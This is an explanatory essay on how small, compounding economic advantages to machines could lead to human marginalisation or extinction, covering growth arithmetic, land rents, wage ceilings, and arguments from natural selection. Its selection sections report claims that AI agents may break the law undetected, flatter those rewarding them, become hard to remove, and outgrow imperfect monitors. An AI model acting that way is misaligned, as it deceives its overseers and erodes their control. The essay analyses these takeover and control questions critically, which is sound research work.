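# How small advantages to machines could add up to human economic marginalisation or extinction

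## What the claim says and how small advantages compound

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do paid work that people used to do, and some writers fear that people will end up subordinate, destitute or extinct even if no machine ever seizes power. In their view, machines gain advantages over people that look trivial in any single year, such as a slightly lighter legal burden, slightly faster growth of savings or a slightly earlier look at a good deal, but these advantages persist and compound over decades. Other writers accept many of the same premises but expect people to end up richer than anyone now alive. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, writes in *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, but would like more people to work on the question.

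A machine advantage here means any lasting difference, however small, in standing, resources or opportunities that favours machines over people. "Machines" covers AI systems, the robots they control, and the firms they run.

### The outcomes

The word "disempowerment" covers several different fates, and evidence for one of them can be worthless as evidence for another.

In relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their living standard but lose their share of wealth and influence. For example, a family that owned half a farming village in 1850 might still have the land, plus a good pension, but own only a thousandth of the town that the village has become. They eat better than their great-grandparents did, but the council no longer consults them. Absolute disempowerment is harsher because people can no longer secure basic needs or affect the decisions that determine whether those needs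 are met. Subordination is more about rank than money. People live under decisions made by machines and have no working way to overturn them, much as a child with a large trust fund may be rich but have no say in where she lives. Extinction means that no humans are left alive.

Compounding alone is almost enough to produce relative disempowerment. Arguments for any other outcome need an extra premise, which writers often leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses this point. It distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which it defines as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining materially prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself meet that definition, since people may keep the right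 to decide, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Extinction requires still more argument. Human populations live in many places and circumstances, and some may adapt to conditions that ruin others, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

In the better-known scenario, very capable AI systems escape control and overpower humanity in one decisive episode. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. The compounding claim resembles the accumulative hypothesis but requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, since people could lose their economic importance while markets are booming.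 It also requires no deceit, because, as 80,000 Hours point out, the systems may follow human directions throughout while competition pushes people to hand over more and more. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jay Chooi, founder of a company that tracks robot capabilities, said that AI could take over the world simply by continuing to do its job of automating everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. A slow loss of share might be harder to detect than a sudden takeover, because there might never be a particular date on which anyone could say that control had been lost.

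### What a small advantage looks like

Machines can have an advantage in standing when the law imposes costs only on firms that employ people. For example, a courier firm with thirty employees has to pay overtime, sick leave and the minimum wage, and schedule rest breaks. A competitor in the same city that consists of delivery robots and a dispatch program has no workers, so labour law doesn't apply to it. Legislators meant these rules to protect workers, not to favour machines. But if compliance costs the first firm 4% of its revenue, the robot firm can charge 4% less for as long as the law stays the same.

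A machine can gain an advantage in resources even if it is no cleverer than its human rival. Suppose a shopkeeper and a machine run their shops equally well, and each shop earns 8% a year on its assets, after upkeep. The shopkeeper spends five of those eight percentage points on housing and feeding her family and reinvests the other three. The machine has no family to support, so all eight are reinvested. Her shop therefore grows at 3% a year, while the machine-run shop grows at 8%.

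As an example of unequal access to opportunities, imagine a property site that sends new listings to software agents the moment they appear and to people in an evening email. By the evening the agents have bought the bargains, though missing any one flat does a buyer little harm. The agents also record every bid and sale, which improves their offers the next day, while the people who read the email learn only that the good flats have gone.

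### Three things that have to hold

Advantages like these leave people with something worse than a smaller share of the economy only if three conditions hold: the advantages last, they compound, and nothing keeps people's living standards above some minimum. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about one of these conditions.

The argument that machines' advantage will last relies on their built-in properties. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a draft wiki page from a research group, includes speed, sheer number, ease of copying, coordination and the absence of permanent death. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly forecasts that technological progress in AI will let it grow systematically faster than human cognitive work, even when technology helps humans. The AI Impacts page also includes the counterargument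 that people have owned software far better than them at particular tasks for decades, and this does not generally seem to have disempowered them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, from sociology, that the best-known gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out strikes, political movements, rival regimes that adopt AI at different speeds, and reactance, the tendency of people to push back when they feel pushed. The objection applies fully to any calculation that holds an advantage constant for a century, because it assumes that no parliament responds in that time. But it does not establish that the advantage would disappear. Jedlička expects trajectories to branch, reverse or jump, and does not estimate how strong the resistance would be.

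An advantage can last forever without compounding. If the owners of both courier firms withdraw all their profits every year, the robot firm stays 4% cheaper but neither firm grows. The advantage compounds only when this year's gain raises next year's growth rate above the rival's, which in this example happens if the robot firm spends its extra profit on more vans.

A modest lead can also become a large one in a single step. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour and to be allotted AI labour according to their relative wealth. A parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly wealth counts. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, while at high values small differences in wealth among the richest households become large differences in the AI labour they command. If the allotment is proportional to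 wealth raised to the power λ, the simplest form of such a rule, a household twice as rich as its neighbour gets twice the AI labour at λ = 1 and four times as much at λ = 2. All the competitors in this model are human, so it supports the claim that small advantages compound but doesn't show who would benefit.

Finally, a floor is anything that stops the losses before people fall below what they need, such as a wage that stays above the cost of living, shares that pay dividends, a pension, or land that machines are not allowed to buy. A single reliable floor prevents destitution however large the machines' share becomes, but it does not prevent subordination, since a pensioner can be secure and have no influence.

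### The arithmetic

Write M for what machines hold and H for what people hold. If the two grow at steady rates g_m and g_h, then after t years

M(t) / H(t) = (M₀ / H₀) × e^((g_m − g_h)t)

where M₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts and e is about 2.718. The difference g_m − g_h is the growth advantage. Only the difference appears in the formula. Whether people's wealth is growing quickly, slowly or not at all has no effect on how fast their share falls.

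In an illustrative case with invented numbers, machines begin with 1% of all wealth. Human wealth grows at 3% a year and machine wealth at 8%, as in the two shops.

| Years from the start | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 89% |
| 92 | 16 | 50% |
| 136 | 59 | 10% |
| 184 | 250 | 1% |

The two sides reach parity after about 92 years, by which time human wealth has grown about 16-fold. After about 184 years the starting positions have swapped, and people hold 1% of everything. They are also about 250 times richer than at the start, which is why an optimist and a pessimist can look at the same row and each feel vindicated. (The rates here compound continuously. With interest added once a year, parity comes about five years later.)

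People's share falls slowly at first. It is still 89% at year 50, and an observer who looked only at shares might reasonably conclude that the worry was overblown. Most of the fall comes in the next ninety years, though neither growth rate changes.

How long machines take to reach parity depends heavily on the size of their growth advantage. Starting from a 1% share, they draw level in about 92 years with a five-point advantage and about 460 years with a one-point advantage. In both cases, the advantage in points multiplied by the number of years is about 460. The starting share matters much less. With a five-point advantage, starting from 0.1% instead of 1% delays parity by only 46 years, so the small share machines hold now is little reassurance. But a very small advantage need not prove fatal soon, because a one-point gap would have to last through four and a half centuries of wars, inventions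 and elections just to bring the two sides level.

The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) reaches a similar curve in a different way. Suppose that in each "economic generation" the existing owners capture 99% of the value and 1% goes to AI newcomers, who then invest it for themselves. If each generation renews the whole stock of wealth, the human share shrinks by 1% each time, falling to half after 69 generations and to a tenth after 229. According to the essay, incumbents in past and present economies have probably kept less than half, and at that rate their share would fall below 1% within seven generations. Rapid growth shortens each generation, so a boom would reduce the existing owners' share faster even as it made them richer.

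For the human share of wealth to head towards zero, wealth must flow from humans to machines and none of it can return through wages, purchases from human firms, theft or tax. That is a strong assumption. In earlier booms, the newcomers who diluted old fortunes were people, and later newcomers diluted their fortunes in turn.

Growth gaps of about the size in the example occur among people. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* reports that the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice the rate for the poorer half of the world. Fortune (2026) cites similar figures from a report by the bank UBS: since 2000, the total wealth in fortunes between $5 million and $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year after inflation, compared with 4% for more ordinary millionaires. At those rates, the ratio of the first group's wealth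 to the second's triples in 25 years.

Such comparisons probably overstate how fast the largest fortunes grow. People who become richer move into the top bracket and bring their money with them, so the bracket can grow faster than any one fortune in it. The overall shares have also moved less than the headline rates might suggest. According to the World Inequality Lab, the richest 0.001% held almost 4% of world wealth in 1995 and hold over 6% today. For their share to rise that much, their wealth had to grow between one and two percentage points a year faster than wealth as a whole. This shows that a growth gap can last for decades, and that existing tax systems have not closed this one. It is weaker evidence that such a gap would open between people and machines.

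### When the thing people need does not grow

In the example, people grow richer every year. If factories could make everything they wanted, a 1% share of a vastly larger economy would leave them very well off. The problem arises with fixed resources, meaning those whose supply hardly grows when their price rises. Land is the standard example.

Suppose the example also includes a resource, all of which is rented to the highest bidders at an auction each year. Each group spends the same fraction of its wealth on bids, so each gets an amount of the resource proportional to its wealth. Suppose also that people need 10% of the resource to stay alive, perhaps because that much farmland grows their food.

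For more than a century people rent far more land than they need, and there is no sign of danger. But their share of the land tracks their share of wealth, which falls to 10% after about 136 years, as the table above shows. By then they are about 59 times richer in produced goods than at the start, yet one year away from hunger, because rent has risen faster than their wealth. Total bids have grown about 580-fold, in line with total wealth, while human wealth has grown only 59-fold, so people's combined bids win about a tenth of the land they once did.

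The example's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the rents do not return to people. If people owned the land, they would receive the rent the machines paid, and they could also refuse to rent out the tenth of the land that feeds them. The danger is to people who must rent land at prices set by what others can pay.

The result also assumes that people spend the same fraction of their wealth on land as machines do, and that the amount of land needed to feed them stays fixed. Hungry people would spend a larger fraction, because they would give up almost anything else before food. If they bid ten times the fraction that machines do, and we generously assume that this does not slow the growth of their savings, they would reach the line after about 182 years instead of 136. Technology could help more by reducing the land needed for each meal. A single improvement would also only postpone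 the date, but if the total land needed to feed people fell by 5% a year, as fast as the growth advantage erodes the human share, they would never reach the line. Population growth would make this harder by increasing the land needed.

The example makes the idea of a floor precise. People are safe if they own enough of whatever cannot grow, or if their need for it shrinks about as fast as their share, but being rich in everything else does not help them.

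### Where the compounding can fail

The formula treats the advantage in its exponent as constant, but the real advantage may change. The compounding can fail if the advantage shrinks as machines multiply, if wealth is transferred back to people, or if people already own the machines.

The machines' advantage could shrink as their numbers grow. Another robot courier is useful in a city that has a hundred but stands idle in a city that has a million. If each additional machine earns less than the one before, g_m falls towards g_h and the shares of wealth stop changing. If the five-point gap in the example halves every twenty years, it adds up to only about 144 point-years over all future time, far short of the 460 needed for parity, and machines never hold more than about 4% of wealth.

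Whether returns would fall like this depends on whether machines are substitutes for workers or complements to them. In economics, a machine is a substitute for a worker if more machines lower the worker's value, and a complement if they raise it. CBS News illustrates substitution with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply than people can. Hammer Co. must buy robots too or close, and either way its workers lose their jobs. A drafting program that lets one of those workers design better hammers, and so earn more, would be a complement.

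In older accounts of growth, adding machines mostly brought diminishing returns because the supply of workers they needed did not grow with them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows how AI could remove this limit. If AI systems are good enough substitutes for people, investment can increase the supply of both workers and equipment, so returns need not fall in the usual way. The result depends on what it costs to build an AI system that can replace a worker flexibly. Estimates of that cost rely on widely varying guesses about how much computation a human brain performs. Growth would also still require energy and land, and a shortage of either could slow it while raising the price of what people need.

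The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work; the rest goes to owners of capital. If Hammer Co. sells 100 units' worth of output and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60%. If it replaced most of its staff with robots, that share might fall to 10%, even if output doubled. If this happened across a whole country, there would be plenty of income, but little of it would reach people as pay, and transfers through taxes and benefits would have to make up the difference.

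The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe, and in North America and Oceania. But its figures also show that effective income tax rates rise for most of the population and then drop sharply for centi-millionaires and billionaires, so the system is weakest where wealth compounds fastest. Even so, a modest yearly tax on machine wealth, if paid out to people, would keep the human share from falling below some minimum. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents. In response to the objection that such companies would hasten disempowerment, it argues that governments can redistribute the gains, with a focus on people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the vote. The thesis of "gradual disempowerment", from Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, is that people lose influence step by step as institutions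 stop needing them. Its central question is how much the vote would be worth once states no longer needed their citizens' work or taxes.

The remaining possibility is that people own the machines. An AI system that belongs to a company owns nothing itself. Its earnings belong to the shareholders, and if the shareholders are people, M is zero however many machines there are, and it stays zero at any rate of growth. The 1% in the worked example therefore assumes either that the law has begun to let machines hold property in their own name, or that people hold the title while machines decide what happens to the wealth.

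*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* makes the premise about control more plausible by comparing it to the position of ordinary shareholders. They own large companies but have little control over them, because managers know more and focus on one firm, while each investor has small stakes in hundreds. If AI managers were faster and better informed than any human board, human ownership might become a formality well before machines legally owned anything.

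Much then depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. Misalignment is the lack of it. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes alignment as making or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that researchers currently emphasise behaviour. If an aligned system manages a pension fund, the pensioners benefit from any growth advantage it has. If the system is misaligned, the fund's wealth should be counted in M, regardless of who the share register lists as the owner.

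Aligning AI with its owners also doesn't determine who those owners are. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that income from AI services will be more concentrated than either ordinary capital or human skill, because skills are spread across billions of people and AI is not. Humans as a group could then still own everything while labour's share of income fell, and a household that relied on wages and owned no shares would be no better off than if the machines owned themselves.

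## The view that competition and selection would displace people

In the oldest argument for displacement, machines are a rival species that multiplies, improves with each generation and needs some of the same resources as people. If machines are even slightly better at turning those resources into more machines, they eventually have nearly all of them. This argument does not depend on wages or ownership.

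### Butler's steam engines and Moravec's marsupials

The English writer Samuel Butler made the argument in June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, he observed that machinery had progressed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals or plants had developed. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals, and that watches might replace clocks as one species replaces another. He concluded that people were building their own successors.

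But Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to wipe them out. People would be subordinate but well fed, and probably better off than before. Machines would look after people because they needed people to build, feed and repair them. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. Butler ends the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine, and adds that if they think this is impossible, their servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke and includes a passage on the courtship of steam engines.

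The roboticist Hans Moravec was less comforting. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. Moravec's example is the land bridge that rose between North and South America. South America had marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. The placental mammals that arrived from the north had only slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, but within a few thousand years, he writes, they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. (The exceptions include the opossums, which spread into North America.)

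Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people without attacking anyone. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people could no longer afford to live and died out. This is the land auction from the worked example above, with industries as the bidders, so the danger is again to people who own nothing scarce, including any who have already sold what they owned.

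Moravec did not think real markets were free enough for this to happen soon. Governments collect taxes and impose other rules that no market would produce. He thought they could use these powers to support people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor, perhaps for a long while". This would require laws that keep the robot industries cooperative, and he still expected robots to eventually take the place of people.

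Joy was more hopeful. In a Salon interview partly preserved in T0Morrow's mailing-list post *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (2000), he replied that people had designed the economic system and could choose to have a social safety net, whether or not it maximised profit. The poster objected that Joy misunderstood spontaneous orders, which are systems, such as markets, that nobody designed. But a safety net only requires that a government can tax the market, whether or not anyone designed it. Joy's reply leaves open the harder question of whether governments could keep taxing industries that were richer and cleverer than they were.

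### The three conditions for selection

Moravec's comparison does not explain why machines that people design would come to behave like competing animals. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, tries to explain this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the point that natural selection does not need genes and works on any population that meets three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin.

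The first condition is variation among members of the population. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because armies, companies and households want different things from them, and because a group of varied systems tends to make fewer errors than a single system.

The second is retention, which means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy code, modify existing models, and reuse designs and training data that worked before. New systems can also imitate old ones. Retention doesn't require biological reproduction or an exact resemblance.

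The third condition is differential fitness, where fitness is the rate at which a variant spreads. Accuracy and low cost help an AI system spread, but less desirable traits might too. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. A company is also more likely to keep a system that is hard to remove from its daily work than one that is easy to switch off.

Small differences in fitness are enough for one kind of agent to displace another. Suppose that 1% of a population of AI agents will break the law when they can get away with it, and that these agents leave 2% more copies per generation than law-abiding ones. By the share formula, they become the majority after about 232 generations. That would take more than two centuries for an animal that breeds once a year, but about nineteen years for AI agents that firms replace every month, and less than five for agents replaced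 every week. These numbers are invented, but Hendrycks argues more generally that selection depends on generations rather than years, and that millions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime.

His more controversial claim is that selection favours selfish agents. If one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones. It will therefore generally do better, and firms will copy whatever does best. Some developers may build only altruistic agents, but others will not, and the others' agents will win the business.

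Having more options isn't always an advantage, though. Someone choosing an agent to manage her savings might well pay extra for one that demonstrably cannot cheat. The argument is strongest where customers cannot check whether an agent cheats, or where the cheating harms a third party whose opinion doesn't affect sales.

Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" too broadly. He defines it by its effects, so an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, whatever its intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Under a definition this broad, selfish AI is almost certain to spread, because useful software spreads. But Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate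 with people. That does not follow, because a payroll program can put a clerk out of work while doing exactly what the employer wants.

His historical evidence has a similar limit. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. At each step, developers gave up some understanding and control in return for performance. This is good evidence that competition can erode a safety property that buyers don't pay for, but not that the systems became selfish in the ordinary sense.

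### When people decide what to copy

An obvious objection is that people decide which AI systems to copy, and can stop, because the systems do not breed. Hendrycks offers web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but they seem to support this objection more than his argument. Microsoft prevented users from removing its Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but users found it slow and insecure and switched to better browsers such as Chrome. Selection gave users what they wanted despite the monopolist's efforts, and Microsoft issued Explorer's final version in 2022.

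Hendrycks accepts that people make the choices but argues that they make them under pressure. A company that refuses to let AI make decisions loses business to one that does, and once the AI has gone a year without mistakes, paying an employee to check its work looks like a waste of money. People also spread things that harm them, such as destructive ideologies. And people may not keep making the choices if AI systems come to design their successors.

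As Butler noticed, human choice is a form of selection. It rewards traits that buyers can see and will pay for, and the danger comes from traits they cannot see. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes model this danger. They assume, in people's favour, that people own all the firms and all the electricity and can unplug any machine.

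Each firm in the model runs one machine, which uses electricity to produce output. The machine's software has a setting, h. The first h units of output become new machines with the same software, and the rest become goods for people. The best setting for people is h = 1, because each machine then replaces itself once and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. A machine with h = 1.1 makes more copies of itself and fewer goods. Copying errors could produce a few machines with h above 1.

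If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices can stop a line of machines that copy themselves too much from outgrowing the others. Buyers pay nothing for such machines, so a firm that has one earns little by running it and gives it less electricity. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so the ones that copy themselves too much multiply. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

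One might expect nearly perfect monitoring to work nearly as well as perfect monitoring, but Ely and Szentes prove that in their model it doesn't. Suppose that buyers see how many copies a machine made, give or take an error of at most a. They become suspicious only if the reading is higher than a normal machine could produce. Even if they then scrap all of the machine's offspring, an over-copier still leaves on average

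h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(1 + a − h) is the probability that the reading looks normal. The faulty line grows if the result is above 1.

Suppose the error is at most 0.1, and larger errors are steadily rarer. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is detected about one time in eight, and its line shrinks, since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. But a machine that makes 1% too many is detected only one time in 200, and its line grows, since 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005. More accurate monitoring catches smaller deviations, but a line with a small enough deviation still grows. The only stable outcome is again the one with no goods for people.

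In this model, markets keep self-promoting machines in check only if AI is perfectly transparent, which no one expects. Ely and Szentes also point out that people and machines never compete directly in the model. People end up worse off because machines that serve them well lose ground to machines that serve them slightly less well.

The model's assumptions limit the result's value as a forecast. The proof requires the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1% too many copies would be detected one time in twenty, and its line would shrink. The model also assumes that people cannot alter the software and that copying errors go unnoticed, whereas real developers can easily check that two copies are identical. Undetected flaws are more likely to enter when developers train a new version, which differs from the old one in ways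 they do not fully understand.

The final outcome is also strange. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, and firms keep the machines running only because doing so costs nothing. The owners of the electricity could shut everything down and be no worse off. The model has no government, and nobody in it reacts as the shops gradually empty.

### The Neanderthal comparison

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a precedent for a human population disappearing because of a small disadvantage. In 1989 the anthropologist Ezra Zubrow published a demographic model in which a small difference in mortality between Neanderthals and modern humans was enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

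Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, later looked for the smallest change that would drive Neanderthals extinct. They simulated three linked groups, starting with 35,000 females, and took birth and death rates from hunter-gatherers and great apes. They counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. Lowering either the fertility of the youngest mothers by 2.7% or infant survival by 0.4% was enough to bring the average population below that line within 10,000 years. That is a decline of about 0.02% a year, too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

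The simulated population had a 26% chance of extinction even without the fertility cut. The 2.7% cut raised this to 53%, and an 8% cut raised it to 93%. The simulation contains no modern humans, so it shows that a slight weakness can be fatal but not that a competitor caused it. If modern humans had a demographic advantage, it probably wasn't longer adult life. Discover's *Short-Lived?* reports that the anthropologist Erik Trinkaus found few older adults in either group and concluded that any advantage must have come from higher fertility or fewer deaths among the young.

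The case that competition with modern humans drove Neanderthals extinct rests partly on geography. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological sites and dates with climate simulations and found that the two groups exploited similar niches, meaning that they lived in similar conditions and used similar resources.

Other models also end in Neanderthal extinction without giving modern humans any advantage. The biologists Oren Kolodny and Marc Feldman built one that included only population sizes and migration, with no natural selection or climate change. It assumed that two species cannot share a niche, so one had to die out in every run. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017), in most runs the Neanderthals were gone within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival. In *Inbreeding, Allee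 effects and stochasticity* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues removed competition as well. They found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck would have put such a small population at considerable risk even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans. In a more recent model, described in Discover's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery*, small Neanderthal groups absorb a few modern human immigrants in each generation until little distinctively Neanderthal ancestry remains.

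Specialists lean towards demographic explanations for the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, surveyed 216 researchers, who rated possible causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. Small population size scored highest of any individual cause, at 4.44.

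This weakens the Neanderthals as an example of a slightly better competitor eliminating a slightly worse one. It also makes them less useful as a guide to what could happen to people today, because there were perhaps 70,000 Neanderthals at most, and a species of more than eight billion does not face a shortage of mates. However, the models in which the newcomers have no advantage partly support the pessimistic view. They suggest that a population can disappear without being worse at anything, as long as the newcomers are numerous and keep arriving. Machines could meet that condition, since factories can produce them much faster than people can raise children.

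### Separate niches and domestication

One species displaces another only if they need the same things. Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals. We just outlasted them* (2017) describes two similar species of mice in Israel. Both are normally nocturnal, but where they live side by side, one is active by day. Neanderthals and modern humans were less able to avoid competing in this way because both were generalists.

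People and machines look like better candidates for coexistence because people need food and machines need electricity, but wheat and solar panels both need sunlit ground. In the textbook model of two competing species, both survive if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. A data centre that runs out of customers before it runs out of land might satisfy this condition. But Moravec's industries compete for energy and space wherever they can find them. If nothing else stops machines from multiplying, they eventually compete with people for farmland.

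People could also find a niche in work that machines do badly. Hendrycks expects AI systems to eventually surpass people at essentially any task. This would close the niche if people must outperform machines at something to find work, but economists dispute that they must.

Butler's comparison with domestication depends on machines continuing to need people. Hendrycks makes a similar point about reciprocity. An AI system about as capable as a person may gain by cooperating with people, but a far more capable one would gain little, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. He doesn't expect kinship to help either, since AI systems would have more in common with one another than with people. He also doubts that greater intelligence would make AI systems kind. For that to happen, moral truths would have to exist, be discoverable by reason and be good for people, and AI systems would have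 to act on them.

So far, though, people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose animals. Hendrycks illustrates selfishness with lions that kill other males' cubs, cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, and flukes that hijack ants, but these animals evolved in the wild. Cattle, which farmers bred for gentleness, are mostly docile although they are much stronger than farmers. AI developers can likewise keep the systems that follow instructions. But breeding only works on traits the breeder can judge. As Hendrycks notes, people who try to reward an AI system for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they believe, so they may end up selecting for flattery.

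Domestication does not guarantee an animal's safety. Butler chose the horse as an example of a creature that people treat well, but after engines took over the horse's work, owners bred far fewer of them.

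## The view that machine labour would push wages below the cost of living

Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, according to *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Steam had taken over long-distance haulage decades before 1901, yet the number of horses kept growing because there was more and more ploughing, carting and short-distance towing to do. The petrol engine could do those jobs too. Clark observes that there was still a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

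Some economists think the same could happen to human workers. Their argument requires only that employers compare the prices of human and machine labour, not that species compete or that machines reproduce themselves.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose a warehouse pays its packers $18 an hour, and it becomes possible to rent a robot that packs as many parcels equally well. The robot costs $15 an hour, which covers interest on its purchase price, wear and electricity. The warehouse then has no reason to pay a packer more than $15. If the rent drops to $5, the most a packer can earn also drops to $5. If the robot also works twice as fast as a person, that maximum drops to $2.50, because an hour of human work saves only half an hour of robot time.

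The $5 ceiling does not depend on what the packer needs to live. If food and a room cost her $6 for every hour she works, she stays below subsistence however hard she works. In an economy with only human workers, pay that falls below subsistence recovers because people starve and workers become scarce. Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025) that pay need not recover once machines can replace the missing workers. Wages can then fall to the cost of running a machine.

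Machine rents cap packers' pay once machines can pack, but a packer can still retrain as a nurse. They cap everyone's pay only under full automation, when machines can do every paid task at least as well as people. For the cap to be low, machines must also be plentiful. While they are scarce, their owners can charge whatever the highest bidder will pay, which keeps the cap high. But high rents attract manufacturers, who build more machines until the rent barely covers the cost of another one. People would still have work where they hold a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less other output to do a task than machines would, but as Barnett argues, this guarantees no minimum wage for that work.

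The ceiling on wages could fall quickly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson calculates a machine's rent as its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which such machines are getting cheaper, because the owner has to recover the interest and the lost resale value. A machine that costs $50,000 and does one person's job would rent for nearly $20,000 a year if interest is 5% and the machine's price halves every two years, or about 35% a year. Ten years later, after five halvings, the rent would be about $620, and a person could earn no more than that for a year of the same work. Hanson's model leaves out electricity and wear, which would stop the fall sooner, and robot bodies may not get cheaper as fast as computer chips.

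### Adding machines to the workforce

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, express perfect substitution in a short formula:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output and K is traditional capital, such as buildings and tools. H and M here are the amounts of human and machine labour, not wealth. Because H and M are added together, only the total amount of labour matters, not whether humans or machines supply it. In a competitive market, each worker earns her marginal product, the extra output that one more worker makes possible.

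Suppose output is the square root of K × (H + M), where K is capital, H is the number of human workers and M is the number of machine workers. With 100 units of capital and 100 people, output is 100 and the wage is 0.5, so people earn half of everything. Now add 300 machine workers. Output doubles to 200, but the wage halves to 0.25, and people's share of output falls to an eighth. The owners of capital, such as buildings and tools, gain because capital has become scarce relative to labour. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that with each extra machine, the existing workforce loses exactly as much pay as the owners of capital gain.

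Perfect machine substitutes are not enough to make people destitute, because investors respond by adding capital. If they quadruple the buildings and tools as well, output rises to 400 and the wage returns to 0.5. People still receive only an eighth of output, but they can buy as much as before. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if capital adjusts without friction, wages may not fall at all, even as the labour share falls towards zero.

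Wages fall permanently when production also needs a fixed resource, such as land. Suppose landowners receive a fifth of all income, labour and capital split the rest equally, and these shares do not change. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls by about three quarters. That fall is surprisingly small for such a large expansion, and a fourfold improvement in technology would cancel it.

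But rents rise about 250-fold over the same period, so the wage now rents only a thousandth as much land. General improvements in technology don't help, because they raise wages and rents in the same proportion. As in the land auction, workers can afford to live only if they need far less land or receive some of the rent. Korinek and Stiglitz think inventors would probably look for ways to use less land once it became the bottleneck. They also argue that taxing landowners' gains wouldn't discourage production, because a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and that governments could use the money to leave everyone better off.

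Near the end of their paper, they consider what happens if people cannot assert ownership of very capable machines. Humans and machines are then in a "Malthusian race", named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. Each side uses resources to do work and to make more of its own kind. Machines keep getting better at both, while human biology barely changes. At first people profit from trading with the machines, because the machines mostly need things that few people want, such as silicon. Later, machines outbid people for land and energy, as in Moravec's account.

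Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the population might shrink because people decide they cannot afford to give enough children the space and education they would want for them. They do not expect this decline to look like a famine. Very low wages might also not show up in the statistics, because employers have little use for workers who are too hungry to work properly. Without public support, these people would be unemployed.

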